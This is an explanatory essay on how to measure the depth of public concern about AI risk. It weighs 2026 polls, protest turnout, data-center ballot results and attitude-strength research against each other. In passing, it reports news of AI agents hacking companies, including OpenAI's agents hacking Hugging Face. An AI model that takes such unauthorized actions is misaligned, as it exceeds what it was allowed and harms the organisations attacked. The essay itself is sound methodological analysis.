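# How to measure the depth of public concern about AI risk

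## What it means for concern to be deep

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned in September 2026 that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But protests about AI remain small. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Jordan Mills, 2026) reports that around 1,000 people attended a November 2026 rally that the campaign group PauseAI described as its largest. In the same month, US voters opposed development in 40 of 41 local ballot contests over data centers, the warehouses of computers that run AI, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Adam Mills, 2026).

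These three numbers are all evidence of how much the public cares about AI risk, meaning any harm that people fear from AI. All three can be right, because a poll, a crowd and a ballot record different things.

Concern is the worry about AI that a person states in a survey. The 73% figure measures concern, because it counts people who chose one of two answers after a pollster raised the subject. Salience is how much an issue matters to a person compared with other issues, and it can be close to zero even when concern is high. After the November elections, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked voters what had driven their vote. AI came last among the options, at 1%, according to the firm's founder, Brent Buchanan, in a *Newsweek* webinar that Adam Mills wrote up.

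An intention is what a person says they will do. For example, people who filled in Pull The Plug's online form, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, said they would join a London march on December 5, 2026. A costly action requires time, money, effort or social risk. For example, KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports that about two dozen people gave up part of a Tuesday in October to stand outside OpenAI's San Francisco office during a walkout that reached 50 US cities.

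Concern is shallow if people state it when asked but it does not survive a trade-off, a delay or a request to act. It is mobilizable if it leads people to spend time, money or effort when someone asks and the practical obstacles are modest. Both definitions are awkward to apply because they depend on how people would respond to situations they may not have faced. Inaction alone does not show that a person's concern is shallow, since perhaps no one asked them to act or the nearest march was 300 miles away. Much of the worry about AI has probably never been tested by a trade-off or a request, so no one yet knows whether it is shallow or mobilizable.

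### Four meanings of depth

Psychologists ran into a similar difficulty with what they call attitude strength. *Testing predictors of attitude strength as determinants of attitude stability* (Conner, Wilding and Norman, 2022) starts from the usual definition, that strong attitudes last and have effects. They can last by staying the same over time or by resisting persuasion, and they can affect what people do or how they process new information. Miller and Peterson (2004) noted that political scientists had studied an attitude's importance, certainty, ambivalence and accessibility (how readily it comes to mind) in largely separate literatures. Eaton, Majka and Visser (2008) argued that attitude strength is an umbrella term for several outcomes with different causes, rather than a single psychological thing.

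"Depth" of concern about AI deserves the same suspicion. It can mean at least four properties.

Intensity is how strongly a person feels the worry when asked about it. Pollsters measure it with graded answers. In the Quinnipiac survey, for example, the 73% who were concerned included 38% who were "very" concerned and 35% who were "somewhat" concerned. Intensity is easy to measure but also easy to inflate, because respondents can say they are very concerned about any number of subjects.

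Concern is stable if the same person would give the same answer months later. National polls can stay flat even when individuals change their minds. Concern about AI ending humanity stood at 45% among American conservatives in 2023 and 44% in 2026, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The same people could have worried throughout, or every conservative who worried in 2023 could have stopped and been replaced by others, since 45 and 44 add up to less than 100. Only a panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly, can distinguish the two cases. Even surveys that repeat the same questions with new samples are scarce. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, built a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies and knew of no comprehensive, long-running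 tracker of AI attitudes in the United States.

Priority, or salience, is how highly people rank AI against other issues. People can give AI low priority and still have opinions about it. Cygnal's respondents put AI last among the reasons for their vote, but when the firm asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, they placed AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug makers.

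Readiness to act is a person's willingness to make sacrifices because of their concern. Of the properties of deep concern, this is the one organizers care about most and the one a single poll question measures worst.

A study of COVID-19 precautions by Conner and colleagues offers some evidence of how far the four go together. Starting in December 2020, they surveyed 477 British adults three times, a month apart, about precautions such as wearing a mask. They measured each person's attitude to each precaution, then eight features of that attitude, and later whether the person had taken the precaution. Importance, meaning how much the precaution mattered to people and how deeply they cared about it, was the best predictor of a stable attitude. It was also the best predictor of whether people's behavior matched their attitude, even after the researchers allowed for stability, so stability alone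 did not explain the link between importance and behavior.

People who felt conflicted had less stable attitudes. That may matter for AI because mixed feelings about it are common. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found Americans hopeful about AI's part in scientific advances but worried about its effect on jobs.

We can't safely assume that this result applies to protest. The participants reported their own behavior, nearly half of the responses claimed full compliance, and officials were advising people to wear masks that winter. Conner and colleagues themselves doubt how far the result extends to other subjects. Their measure of importance also doesn't show priority, since a person can rate ten issues extremely important but put only one first. The study does support asking people how much AI matters to them as well as how much it worries them.

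*Attitude Strength* (2023), a review of research since the mid-1990s, recommends treating each property as measurable both subjectively and structurally, and finds some use in each approach. Researchers could measure stability subjectively by asking people whether they expect to feel the same in a year, and structurally by interviewing them again a year later to see whether they do.

Concern can have some of these properties without the others, as in the case of Dana, an invented respondent who lives in a small Ohio town. She tells a pollster in March, and again in September, that she is very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Her concern is intense and, as far as two calls can establish, stable. But when the pollster asks what will decide her vote, she talks about her mother's care costs and the price of groceries, and AI would not be among her top ten issues. When a friend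 forwards an invitation to a protest two hours away, Dana means to reply but never does. In November she votes to keep data centers out of the town, mainly because of her electricity bill.

Dana's brother-in-law, an illustrator, tells the same pollster that he is not so concerned about human survival. He has given up four evenings this autumn to a union committee on AI and layoffs. Dana is the more worried of the two on the pollster's scale, but an organizer looking for volunteers would call him first.

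### A ladder of actions

Acts differ in what they cost, and it helps to set them out roughly from cheap to expensive.

| Act | What it takes | What can produce it besides commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a poll | A few minutes, and the pollster makes the contact | Politeness, the wording of the question |
| Signing a petition or joining a list | Under a minute and an email address | A friend's link, an alarming headline |
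| Writing to a legislator | Ten minutes to an hour | A campaign's ready-made letter |
| Registering for an event | A minute now, with the real cost still to come | A wish to keep the option open |
| Attending | Half a day, travel, public exposure | Friends who are going, curiosity, living nearby |
| Donating | Money | A high income |
| Volunteering | Hours a week, perhaps for months | Free time, a wish for company |

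The order is only approximate. Registering takes less effort than writing to a legislator, but ranks above it because it points to a more demanding step. For the London march, people registered by typing a name, an email address and a postcode and ticking a consent box. The same form, from Pull The Plug, had boxes for people who wanted to help with outreach or fundraising, but ticking one shows only an intention to volunteer. The effort an action takes also varies from person to person. Giving up a Saturday afternoon is much harder for a nurse on shifts in Cumbria than for a student in central London, and some people would find it easier to give $50 than to write a letter.

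An act that demands more of people is stronger evidence of deep concern if it deters proportionally more of the mildly worried than of the committed. Suppose a town has 10,000 people who worry about AI, of whom 1,000 are committed and 9,000 only mildly worried. If 90% of the committed and 30% of the mildly worried sign a petition, there are 900 and 2,700 signatures, so one signer in four is committed. If 10% of the committed and 0.1% of the mildly worried join a march, 100 and 9 people attend, so 92% of the marchers are committed. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two groups' rates of acting, which is 3 for the petition (90% over 30%) and 100 for the march (10% over 0.1%). Multiplying the starting odds of commitment, 1 to 9, by that ratio gives the odds that a person who has acted is committed.

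The march also misses 900 of the 1,000 committed people. Among the 9,891 people who stayed away, 9% are committed, compared with 10% of the whole group. Among the 6,400 who did not sign the petition, fewer than 2% are. In this example, failing to sign is fairly good evidence of weak commitment, while failing to march is almost no evidence of it. Marching is informative about the people who march, but a small crowd is poor evidence that the public does not care.

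Real campaigns follow the same pattern, though nobody has such clean numbers for them. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's British branch within days in September 2026, after news of AI agents hacking companies and warnings of human extinction. The branch's first protest, in 2023, had two people. Dividing the 1,000 people at November's rally by the tens of thousands of sign-ups would not give a meaningful conversion rate, the share of people at one step who take the next, unless we knew how many of those who signed up heard about the rally or lived within reach of it.

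### Four objects of concern

"Concern about AI" also doesn't specify what people are concerned about. At least four concerns need to be treated separately. The first is loss of control, the fear that AI systems will act against people and that people will be unable to stop them, with human extinction as the extreme case. The second is harm to jobs and children. The third is misuse, the fear of what other people will do with AI. The fourth is local data centers, which people may oppose without having any view about AI.

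Pollsters can distinguish between some of these concerns by making respondents choose. When the Quinnipiac University Poll did so, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm. Only 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing harm, although 73% had some concern about human survival.

Concern about jobs should be further divided into concern about other people's jobs and concern about one's own. Dreksler and colleagues cite a British survey from May 2023 in which 64% of adults expected robotics and AI to destroy more jobs than they created, while 14% worried about their current job. These figures are old, and worry about one's own work has been rising. By early 2025, 28% of British adults were fairly or very worried that automation would take over their type of work in their lifetime. The gap still matters for measuring depth, because worrying about "employment" in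 general and worrying about next year's rent are unlikely to affect a person equally.

Data centers are the most distinct of the four. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists voters' objections: demand for water and electricity, land use, noise from cooling systems and generators, and strain on local grids. A voter can hold any of these objections without believing that AI is dangerous. The partisan pattern also looks different. In YouGov's figures, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives now worry about AI ending humanity, but the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily, speaking at the *Newsweek* webinar, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the areas that voted to restrict data centers. Votes by area and answers by individuals are not strictly comparable, but if opposition to data centers were mostly fear of extinction,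 one would expect a wider partisan gap in those votes.

These concerns partly overlap. Persily also thought that broader anxieties about AI affected how people saw the buildings, and participants in Buchanan's focus groups called them "soulless" and wondered whether they would expand surveillance. The concerns overlap more at protests. At a rally outside OpenAI for a freeze on AI development, KQED found one sign about water and data centers and another about the unelected power of technology companies, so a head count there combines support for several causes.

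### Who needs the answer

Campaigners have the most immediate use for a measure of depth. A group that expects everyone in a 73% poll majority to turn out will book a large square and fill only a corner of it, and photographs of the empty space will help its opponents. If it instead assumes that only the people who came to its last protest support it, it will keep holding pickets of two dozen and may have nobody ready to write back when thousands of people join in a week.

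Legislators who misjudge the depth of public concern risk either spending a year on an AI bill that no voter will reward or facing an opponent who has noticed a concern they missed. Trapnell reports that Sherrod Brown made data centers a central pillar of his Senate campaign in Ohio, called the sitting senator "the face of data centers", and won. One victory cannot establish that the issue won him the seat, but few incumbents will want to risk a similar challenge.

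Companies can misjudge what people are concerned about as easily as how deeply they are concerned. A developer that reads AI's 1% as public consent may buy land in a town that is about to ban the project. A developer that recognizes anger but attributes it to ignorance of what data centers do may spend its money on explanations. In Buchanan's focus groups, telling people that data centers power GPS and Netflix did little to persuade some of them, because those services already seemed to work fine. An AI company that overestimates the depth of concern might hold back a useful product over a worry that its customers would have set aside within a month.

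Researchers who misjudge the depth of public concern mostly lose accuracy, but other people then act on their mistakes. Dreksler and colleagues warn that AI governance may lose legitimacy and effectiveness if it ignores what people think and feel about AI. Researchers who equate concern with commitment will forecast a mass movement that doesn't happen. It is also a mistake to treat small crowds as evidence of indifference, because this overlooks people like Dana, whom nobody has yet asked to do anything she could manage on a weekday evening in her own town.

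## Reading a poll that reports concern about AI

Two national polls from late September 2026 show how American pollsters now measure concern about AI. The Quinnipiac University Poll interviewed 1,202 adults from September 24 to 27, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points (Claims Journal, *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds*, 2026). The AP-NORC Center, a joint project of the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, questioned 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, with a margin of 2.9 points. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) summarizes the results, and Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) carries the AP's longer account.

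| Pollster | Question, as the published summaries word it | Answers | Harm that the question names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | How concerned are you that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival"? | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so, 11% not at all | Loss of control or extinction |
| Quinnipiac | Should AI developers have to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development"? | 86% support, 9% oppose | None |
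| AP-NORC | Is AI in the US developing too fast, about right or too slow? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow | None |
| AP-NORC | How important is it for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control? | About 8 in 10 extremely or very important | Loss of control |

Both pollsters choose people at random, Quinnipiac by dialing phone numbers and AP-NORC from a standing panel, so there is little reason to doubt that most Americans would give these answers to these questions. But a margin of error covers only chance variation in who is selected, not the effect of question wording, which can be several times larger.

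Two of the four questions don't mention any harm. A person who thinks AI is developing "too fast" may be thinking of jobs, children, deepfakes or a planned data center. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the AP that his main concern was losing jobs to AI, including his own, but he also mentioned the *Terminator* films. A reader who sees only a headline about the 64% can't distinguish between these two fears.

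### Why a worried answer comes easily

In both polls, the pollster raised the subject. Respondents who rarely think about human extinction are still asked about it, and the question itself suggests a reason to worry. Open-ended questions about the country's most important problem avoid this by not naming a topic.

Poll respondents can also express concern without having to give anything up. AP-NORC's respondents could call every goal very important, and many came close to doing so. About 8 in 10 gave that rating to human control, and about as many gave it to protecting workers. Most also gave it to both limiting environmental harm and growing the economy, though a government may have to trade one for the other. In Quinnipiac's survey, 81% put safety before innovation and 69% agreed that staying ahead of China mattered. Claims Journal points out that it is unclear how people would rank safety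 against staying ahead of China.

Quinnipiac's question about safety standards does mention a possible drawback, slower development. That makes the 86% result only slightly more informative than if the question had left it out, because 53% of respondents in the same survey expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and many of them may see slower development as a benefit.

Some respondents also tend to agree with whatever statement they hear, a habit that survey researchers call acquiescence. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser's *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981) gives the classic demonstration. About 60% of one group agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 57% of another group agreed that social conditions were more to blame. Acquiescence may also affect the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes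 on AI* (2026), in which 69.5% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones. Those figures add up to 121%, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements. Many of them may sincerely expect both outcomes, since the statements don't conflict, and the percentages alone can't separate these people from those who tend to agree with any statement.

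Pollsters can also hide uncertainty by leaving out a "no opinion" answer. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* reports that 89% of adults support making companies disclose safety-test results and 11% oppose it, which leaves nobody undecided about a fairly technical rule. In a Gallup poll, 32% said they were unsure how American AI development compared with other countries'. Gallup's question was partly factual, and people may find it easier to admit ignorance on such questions, but uncertainty about AI seems unlikely to disappear entirely when the subject is regulation.

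The sponsor's choice of words matters too. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that 78% preferred mandatory safety standards and 8% preferred no regulation. The description of the standards mentioned preventing AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control, while the option without regulation placed all responsibility on users, so the second option was unlikely to win. To its credit, the institute also reported that support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight wordings, and it acknowledges that the size of the majority depends on the question.

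Social pressure could instead lead people to understate a fear of extinction to avoid looking unhinged. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, suggested this after polling 2,444 American adults in April 2023. It tested the idea by asking them what share of the public thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years. Their average guess was 18%, but only 9% held that view themselves. People may be bad at such guesses, but the result gives no sign that respondents were exaggerating their own fears.

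### Opinions made up on the spot

The more basic worry is that some respondents have no opinion on the question. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse examined interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, about 13 in 20 people took the same side two years later, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin. On whether government should leave housing and electric power to private business, people's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers about as well as they predicted their 1958 answers. If people had been slowly changing their minds, the longer gap should have produced more change. Converse concluded that a minority held firm views and the others were answering more or less at random. Researchers use the term "nonattitude" for an answer that a person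 with no settled opinion makes up on the spot.

Other political scientists have interpreted the same instability more charitably. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that much of it came from vague questions, and that opinions looked far steadier once he corrected for measurement error. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), John Zaller proposed that people hold a mixture of half-formed and conflicting thoughts and answer from whichever ones are on their minds at the time. His account seems to fit opinion about AI well. Someone may be pleased with a chatbot, annoyed about an electricity bill and uneasy about rogue AI agents, and a question about human survival brings the unease to mind.

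Researchers have tested for nonattitudes more directly by asking about laws that don't exist. In a 1980 study, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about repealing the fictitious "1975 Public Affairs Act". About a third gave an opinion. When the interviewer first asked whether people had a view, the share dropped to about a tenth or less. *The Washington Post* repeated the question nationally in 1995, and 43% took a side. That rose to 53% when the question mentioned that President Clinton, or the Republicans in Congress, wanted the act repealed. In Britain, Patrick Sturgis and Patten Smith found in 2010 that people who called themselves interested in politics were more likely to give opinions on made-up issues, while people who knew more about politics were less likely to.

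Most people have heard of AI, but many say they know little about it. In March 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll described AI to 1,397 adults as "technology that enables computers to complete tasks that humans typically do", and 19% said they knew hardly anything about it. The interviewers then asked, "How concerned are you about AI", and read out four answers, none of them "no opinion". Of the people who said they knew hardly anything, 96% picked one of the four, and 70% said they were very or somewhat concerned. They may well be concerned, since people can worry about a technology without understanding it, but most of them probably don't have a settled view.

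Suppose, as a rough illustration, that 30% of Quinnipiac's September respondents had no settled view about AI and human survival. If they split evenly between concerned and unconcerned answers, they would make up 15 points of the 73% who reported concern, and 58% of adults would have a settled concern. If the question led four-fifths of them to give a concerned answer, they would make up 24 points, leaving 49%. The 30% is an assumption, borrowed loosely from the Cincinnati experiment, and the true share could be much lower. Even at 30%, about half of adults would still have a settled concern.

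### What changes when the wording changes

Two polls from 2025 seem to disagree about whether Americans like AI. Ipsos found them about evenly split, with 42% seeing more benefits than drawbacks and 41% the opposite. Pew found 50% concerned and 10% excited. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* compares these polls and attributes the difference partly to their questions. Ipsos asked about "products and services using artificial intelligence", which calls to mind a chatbot or a phone, while Pew asked about feelings.

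To see what people meant by "AI", Second Raven put the Ipsos statement to 500 adults in October 2025 and had an AI interviewer ask what they had been picturing. Most were thinking of tools such as ChatGPT, but some had fitness trackers, search algorithms or something futuristic in mind. The larger divide was between people who considered only AI's effects on individuals and the 36% who brought in effects on society, such as lost jobs or surveillance. In the first group, 62% agreed that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks and 10% disagreed. In the second, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

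A poll could therefore record a shift in opinion when people have only started thinking about a different side of AI. If the share thinking about society rose from 36% to 64%, and each group kept its present answers, overall agreement would fall from about 51% to 42%. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because the interviewer asked for reasons after people had answered, and some respondents may have chosen reasons to fit their answers. Second Raven's overall result, 50% to 20%, also differs a good deal from Ipsos's 42% to 41%. The statement was the same in both polls, so something else, perhaps the sample or the answer options, must explain the difference.

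Earlier polls show how ambiguous the word "concerned" can be. In April 2023, 46% of Americans told YouGov that they were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. In the same month, Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects of any kind, and 72% answered a little or not at all. Rethink Priorities pointed out that people may take a question about concern to be about how likely the outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they actually feel. Public worry has grown since 2023, so the old percentages are no guide to today's, but the word is still ambiguous. The 73% probably includes many people who consider extinction a serious possibility but rarely worry about it.

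Wording even affects which groups look most worried. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters whether they were more excited or more concerned about AI, 41% of those under 35 and 73% of those 65 and older said they were more concerned. AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among people 60 and older, Fortune reports. In Quinnipiac's March survey, the shares who were "very concerned" were nearly equal, at 35% of Gen Z and 39% of baby boomers. The samples also differ, since one poll covered likely voters and the other two covered all adults. An organizer who used only one of these polls to choose an audience by age could easily choose the wrong age group.

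Several pollsters have found a majority using different wording, so the direction of opinion is fairly secure, even if its depth is not. CBS News also found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. A different poll that month asked about risk instead of concern, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds saw a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

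### Distant catastrophe and present harm

Concern about AI can cover many different harms, and some critics have suggested that talk of extinction distracts the public from those AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested that idea in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The participants lived in the United States and the United Kingdom, according to Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*. They saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present effects on society, or emphasized its benefits.

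Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, such as biased decisions and lost jobs. So concern about one doesn't seem to reduce concern about the other, at least within a survey. In every condition, people were much more concerned about present harms than about existential ones.

The finding that a few headlines raised concern about catastrophe is more of a problem for judging depth. Quinnipiac's September interviews followed months of such headlines, including news in July that OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Some of the 73% may therefore have been reacting to recent news, and their concern could fade with it. But other answers barely changed. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in March and 53% in September.

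American surveys show gaps similar to the one British pollsters found between worry about jobs in general and worry about one's own. *Study Report*, Travis M.'s survey of 403 Americans for the website Clearer Thinking, found that 43% were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, while only 2.4% were more concerned about their own lives. In Quinnipiac's September survey, 73% of adults were concerned about human survival, but in its March survey only 30% of employed adults were concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete. Human extinction would presumably affect these workers too, so many people seem to answer the survival question as a judgment about the world, without imagining what would happen to them.

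Some campaigners have concluded from such results that they should emphasize nearby harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilization, and that concern rises more with messages about harms such as job loss and damage to relationships or mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people, but such a test measures concern only through survey answers. Their paper also came out ten months before PauseAI's British branch gained tens of thousands of sign-ups amid warnings of extinction. It remains unclear which message mobilizes more people.

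### Signs of a strong attitude

Laura Glasman and Dolores Albarracín combined results from 128 experimental conditions, with 4,598 participants, in *Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior* (2006). Attitudes predicted later behavior better when they came easily to mind and stayed stable. Direct experience made attitudes easier to recall, and certainty made them more stable. Attitudes also predicted behavior better among people who had thought about only one side of the issue.

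If these results carry over to AI, concern about data centers and jobs should lead to action more reliably than concern about human extinction, even where the poll percentages are the same. Many people have received a higher electricity bill or seen an employer stop hiring, but nobody has direct experience of losing control of a superhuman system. This is a prediction, because most of the experiments dealt with attitudes that participants had only just formed, often toward fairly trivial things.

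About 8 in 10 people told AP-NORC that human control of AI should be important to the government. That differs from saying the issue is important to them, though the two are easy to confuse. Personal importance was the best predictor in Conner and colleagues' study of COVID-19 precautions.

The evidence is mixed on whether people who know more about AI are more concerned about it. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 50% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. Travis M. found no relationship between self-rated knowledge and concern. Both relied on people's ratings of their own knowledge, and people may overstate what they know. Still, neither result supports the view that worry about AI comes mainly from ignorance.

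Stability is harder to judge from published figures. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% of Americans thought there was too little regulation of AI in early 2026, and 68% thought so that summer. Like YouGov's figures for conservatives, these are totals, so they cannot show whether individuals changed their minds.

Another result from Travis M. makes it harder to separate the four objects of concern. Participants rated 16 possible harms, from deepfakes to superintelligence, and a single factor explained about half of the variation in their answers. People who worried about one harm tended to worry about the others. They may feel a general unease about AI and express it about whichever harm the pollster names, or they may have favored the same part of the scale each time because all 16 questions used the same format. Either way, a high figure for one harm is weak evidence that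 people care about that harm in particular.

### A checklist for a published poll

Few polls will pass all of these checks. The more a poll passes, the more its percentages reveal about depth.

1. Read the full question and the answers on offer, and note which harm it names. If it says only "AI", the result is not evidence of concern about extinction, or about data centers.
2. See whether an open question came first. People who bring up AI before the pollster does are more likely to have been thinking about it.
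3. Look for split wording, in which random halves of the sample get different versions. Failing that, compare questions within the poll. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 57% would ban a local data center if the alternative was one with no AI-specific rules, but 38% would if the alternative came with safeguards. Switching is perfectly sensible, but it means that many supporters of the ban would accept a compromise.
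4. Check whether respondents heard counterarguments. The University of Maryland had people weigh arguments for and against regulation, including that companies can respond to risks faster than government. Afterward, 79% still favored making some AI programs pass a government test before use, compared with 81% in 2024. That support is probably firmer than the 89% in Verasight's poll.
5. Find the "don't know" share. If it is close to zero on a technical subject, ask whether the pollster offered the option.
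6. Separate the strongest answer, such as "very concerned", from the next one.
7. Look for follow-up questions on how certain people are and how much the issue matters to them personally. A question about willingness to act is useful too, but needs its own discount.
8. Ask whether the pollster interviewed the same people again, and how many gave the same answer.
9. Find out who paid for the poll and whether they published every question, including those with disappointing results.

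## Measuring how high AI ranks among people's priorities

In March 2026, 61% of Americans worried "a great deal" about access to healthcare and its cost, according to Gallup's *Healthcare Reclaims Top Spot Among U.S. Domestic Worries*. In the same month, 3% named healthcare when Gallup asked for the country's most important problem. The 3% doesn't mean that Americans don't care about healthcare. To get the 61%, Gallup raised the subject itself and let people worry about 16 issues at once. To be counted in the 3%, people had to think of healthcare themselves and put it ahead of everything else.

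AI's rank depends on the question format in the same way, so a claim that AI is a low priority means little until we know which format the pollster used.

### The open question

Gallup asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" People answer in their own words, and Gallup sorts the answers into several dozen categories. In July, Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 adults by phone. Some people name more than one problem, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

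This format leaves little room for respondents to agree by default or make up an opinion about AI on the spot, but it misses lower priorities. Someone whose third-biggest worry is AI looks the same in the results as someone who never thinks about it.

The table shows the leading answers in 2026, taken from the July release and Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, alongside the category closest to AI. September is the latest month in the series.

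| % of US adults naming it | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government, poor leadership | 32 | 29 | 28 | 28 | 26 | 26 | 28 | 25 | 30 |
| Cost of living, inflation | 11 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 15 | 14 | 11 | 16 | 13 |
| Economy in general | 9 | 11 | 15 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 11 | 14 | 11 |
| Immigration | 10 | 20 | 14 | 11 | 8 | 9 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
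| War in the Middle East | 1 | <0.5 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Advancement of computers/technology | <0.5 | <0.5 | <0.5 | 1 | <0.5 | <0.5 | <0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Gallup has no separate category for AI, so the 1% in the bottom row is not the share of Americans who named AI. Some of those answers may have been about phones or social media, and some answers about AI may be in other rows. Gallup's coders could file "AI is taking our jobs" under unemployment, which was at 1% in September, and a complaint about data centers and electricity bills under the cost of living. Unusual answers go into "other non-economic", which was at 5%. If every answer under technology, unemployment and "other" had been about AI, the total would be 7%, plus any complaints about bills. The true figure is probably much closer to 1%, because Gallup would have good reason to create a category for AI if one person in twenty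 were naming it.

The share of people who call technology the country's biggest problem shows no clear trend. It was also 1% in December 2025, according to Gallup's June release (Gallup, 2026). It reached 1% in both August and September, the first time this year it had done so in two consecutive months, but the margin of error on so small a share is about 0.8 points, so the change could easily be chance. Meanwhile, Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% of workers now worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. Worry about AI and work has spread to many more people than the view that technology is the country's biggest problem.

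Open-ended questions that allow several answers capture more of people's lower priorities. AP-NORC's *2026* (2025) asked 1,146 adults in December 2025 to list up to five problems they wanted the government to work on. Unemployment or jobs came up in 14% of answers, compared with 1% to 3% in Gallup's series this year. AI still missed the top ten. Taxes ranked tenth at 13%, so the figure for AI could be anywhere from zero to about 13%. The poll also came before most of this year's news about AI.

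Published charts can also leave out issues that few people name. Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters in July which one issue they most wanted congressional candidates to discuss, but its chart showed only answers given by at least 4% of them. The share naming AI could have been three times the share in Gallup's technology row and still not have appeared. Following AI's rise as a priority therefore requires the full list of answers.

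The question's position in the survey matters too. In an October poll of 1,381 registered voters, The Economist/YouGov (2026) put the open question third and the questions about AI 28th to 31st. Asking about AI first would have reminded people of it just before they said what mattered most to them.

### Importance and how bad things are

The political scientist Christopher Wlezien objected in *On the Salience of Political Issues* (2005) that the most-important-problem question mixes how much an issue matters to people with how much of a problem it is at the moment. Someone can care a great deal about an issue but not mention it because it is going well.

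The percentage of people who name an issue depends on what else is going wrong, as well as on the issue itself. Gallup's figures for the economy illustrate this. In February 2009, during the financial crisis, 86% of Americans named an economic problem. In January 2020, when 62% rated economic conditions as excellent or good, only 10% named one, though Americans surely still cared about their jobs and savings. By July 2020, only 29% rated conditions that highly, yet just 9% named an economic problem, because people were naming the pandemic and other troubles instead.

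Wlezien analyzed several decades of Americans' answers and concluded that most of the movement came from changes in how bad things were. Rewording the question doesn't seem to help much. In *Distinguishing Between Most Important Problems and Issues?* (2011), Will Jennings and Wlezien compared answers about the most important "problem" with those about the most important "issue" and found that the two moved in much the same way.

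Concern about war follows the same pattern. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026), a survey of 107 countries, found that safety and security dominated answers in countries with violent conflict but rarely came first in peaceful ones. In the United States, mentions of war in the Middle East rose from below 0.5% in February to 8% in April. The war with Iran also topped the open-ended tracker in Napolitan News Service's *In Their Own Words* (2026) for several weeks before the economy returned to first place.

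Wlezien's objection applies most strongly to concern about losing control of AI. Gallup asks about problems facing the country "today", and a person who thinks AI has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone in the next 20 years could still honestly answer "inflation". Job losses and data centers are already problems for some people, so the question is less likely to miss concern about them. If mentions of AI jumped after a serious accident, that would mostly show that people thought AI was going worse, and they might care about survival only as much as before.

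The question mixes importance with urgency, but this may be less of a flaw for an organizer. People tend to protest about things that are going wrong, and it is difficult to recruit them for a cause they consider important but not urgent. The question could therefore be a fair guide to what people will act on soon, even though it is a poor measure of what they value.

Pollsters can ask separately how big a problem people think an issue is now and how important they consider it. In April, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,103 adults whether various issues were "a very big problem for the country". In the fall it asked registered voters how important issues were to their vote, and 84% called the economy very important (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). A pollster who asked both questions about loss of control over AI might well find that more people consider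 it very important than consider it a very big problem already.

### Rating a list and choosing the top three

Some polls give people a list of issues and ask how important each one is. A far larger share of people call AI important in this format than name it in Gallup's open question. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that in an October AP-NORC poll of 1,119 adults, 35% counted AI among the most important issues for their vote. The share was 85% for the economy, 84% for the cost of living, 69% for healthcare and 64% for the war with Iran. In a Gallup poll the same month, 30% of registered voters rated data center construction extremely important to their vote, compared with 47% for the situation in Iran.

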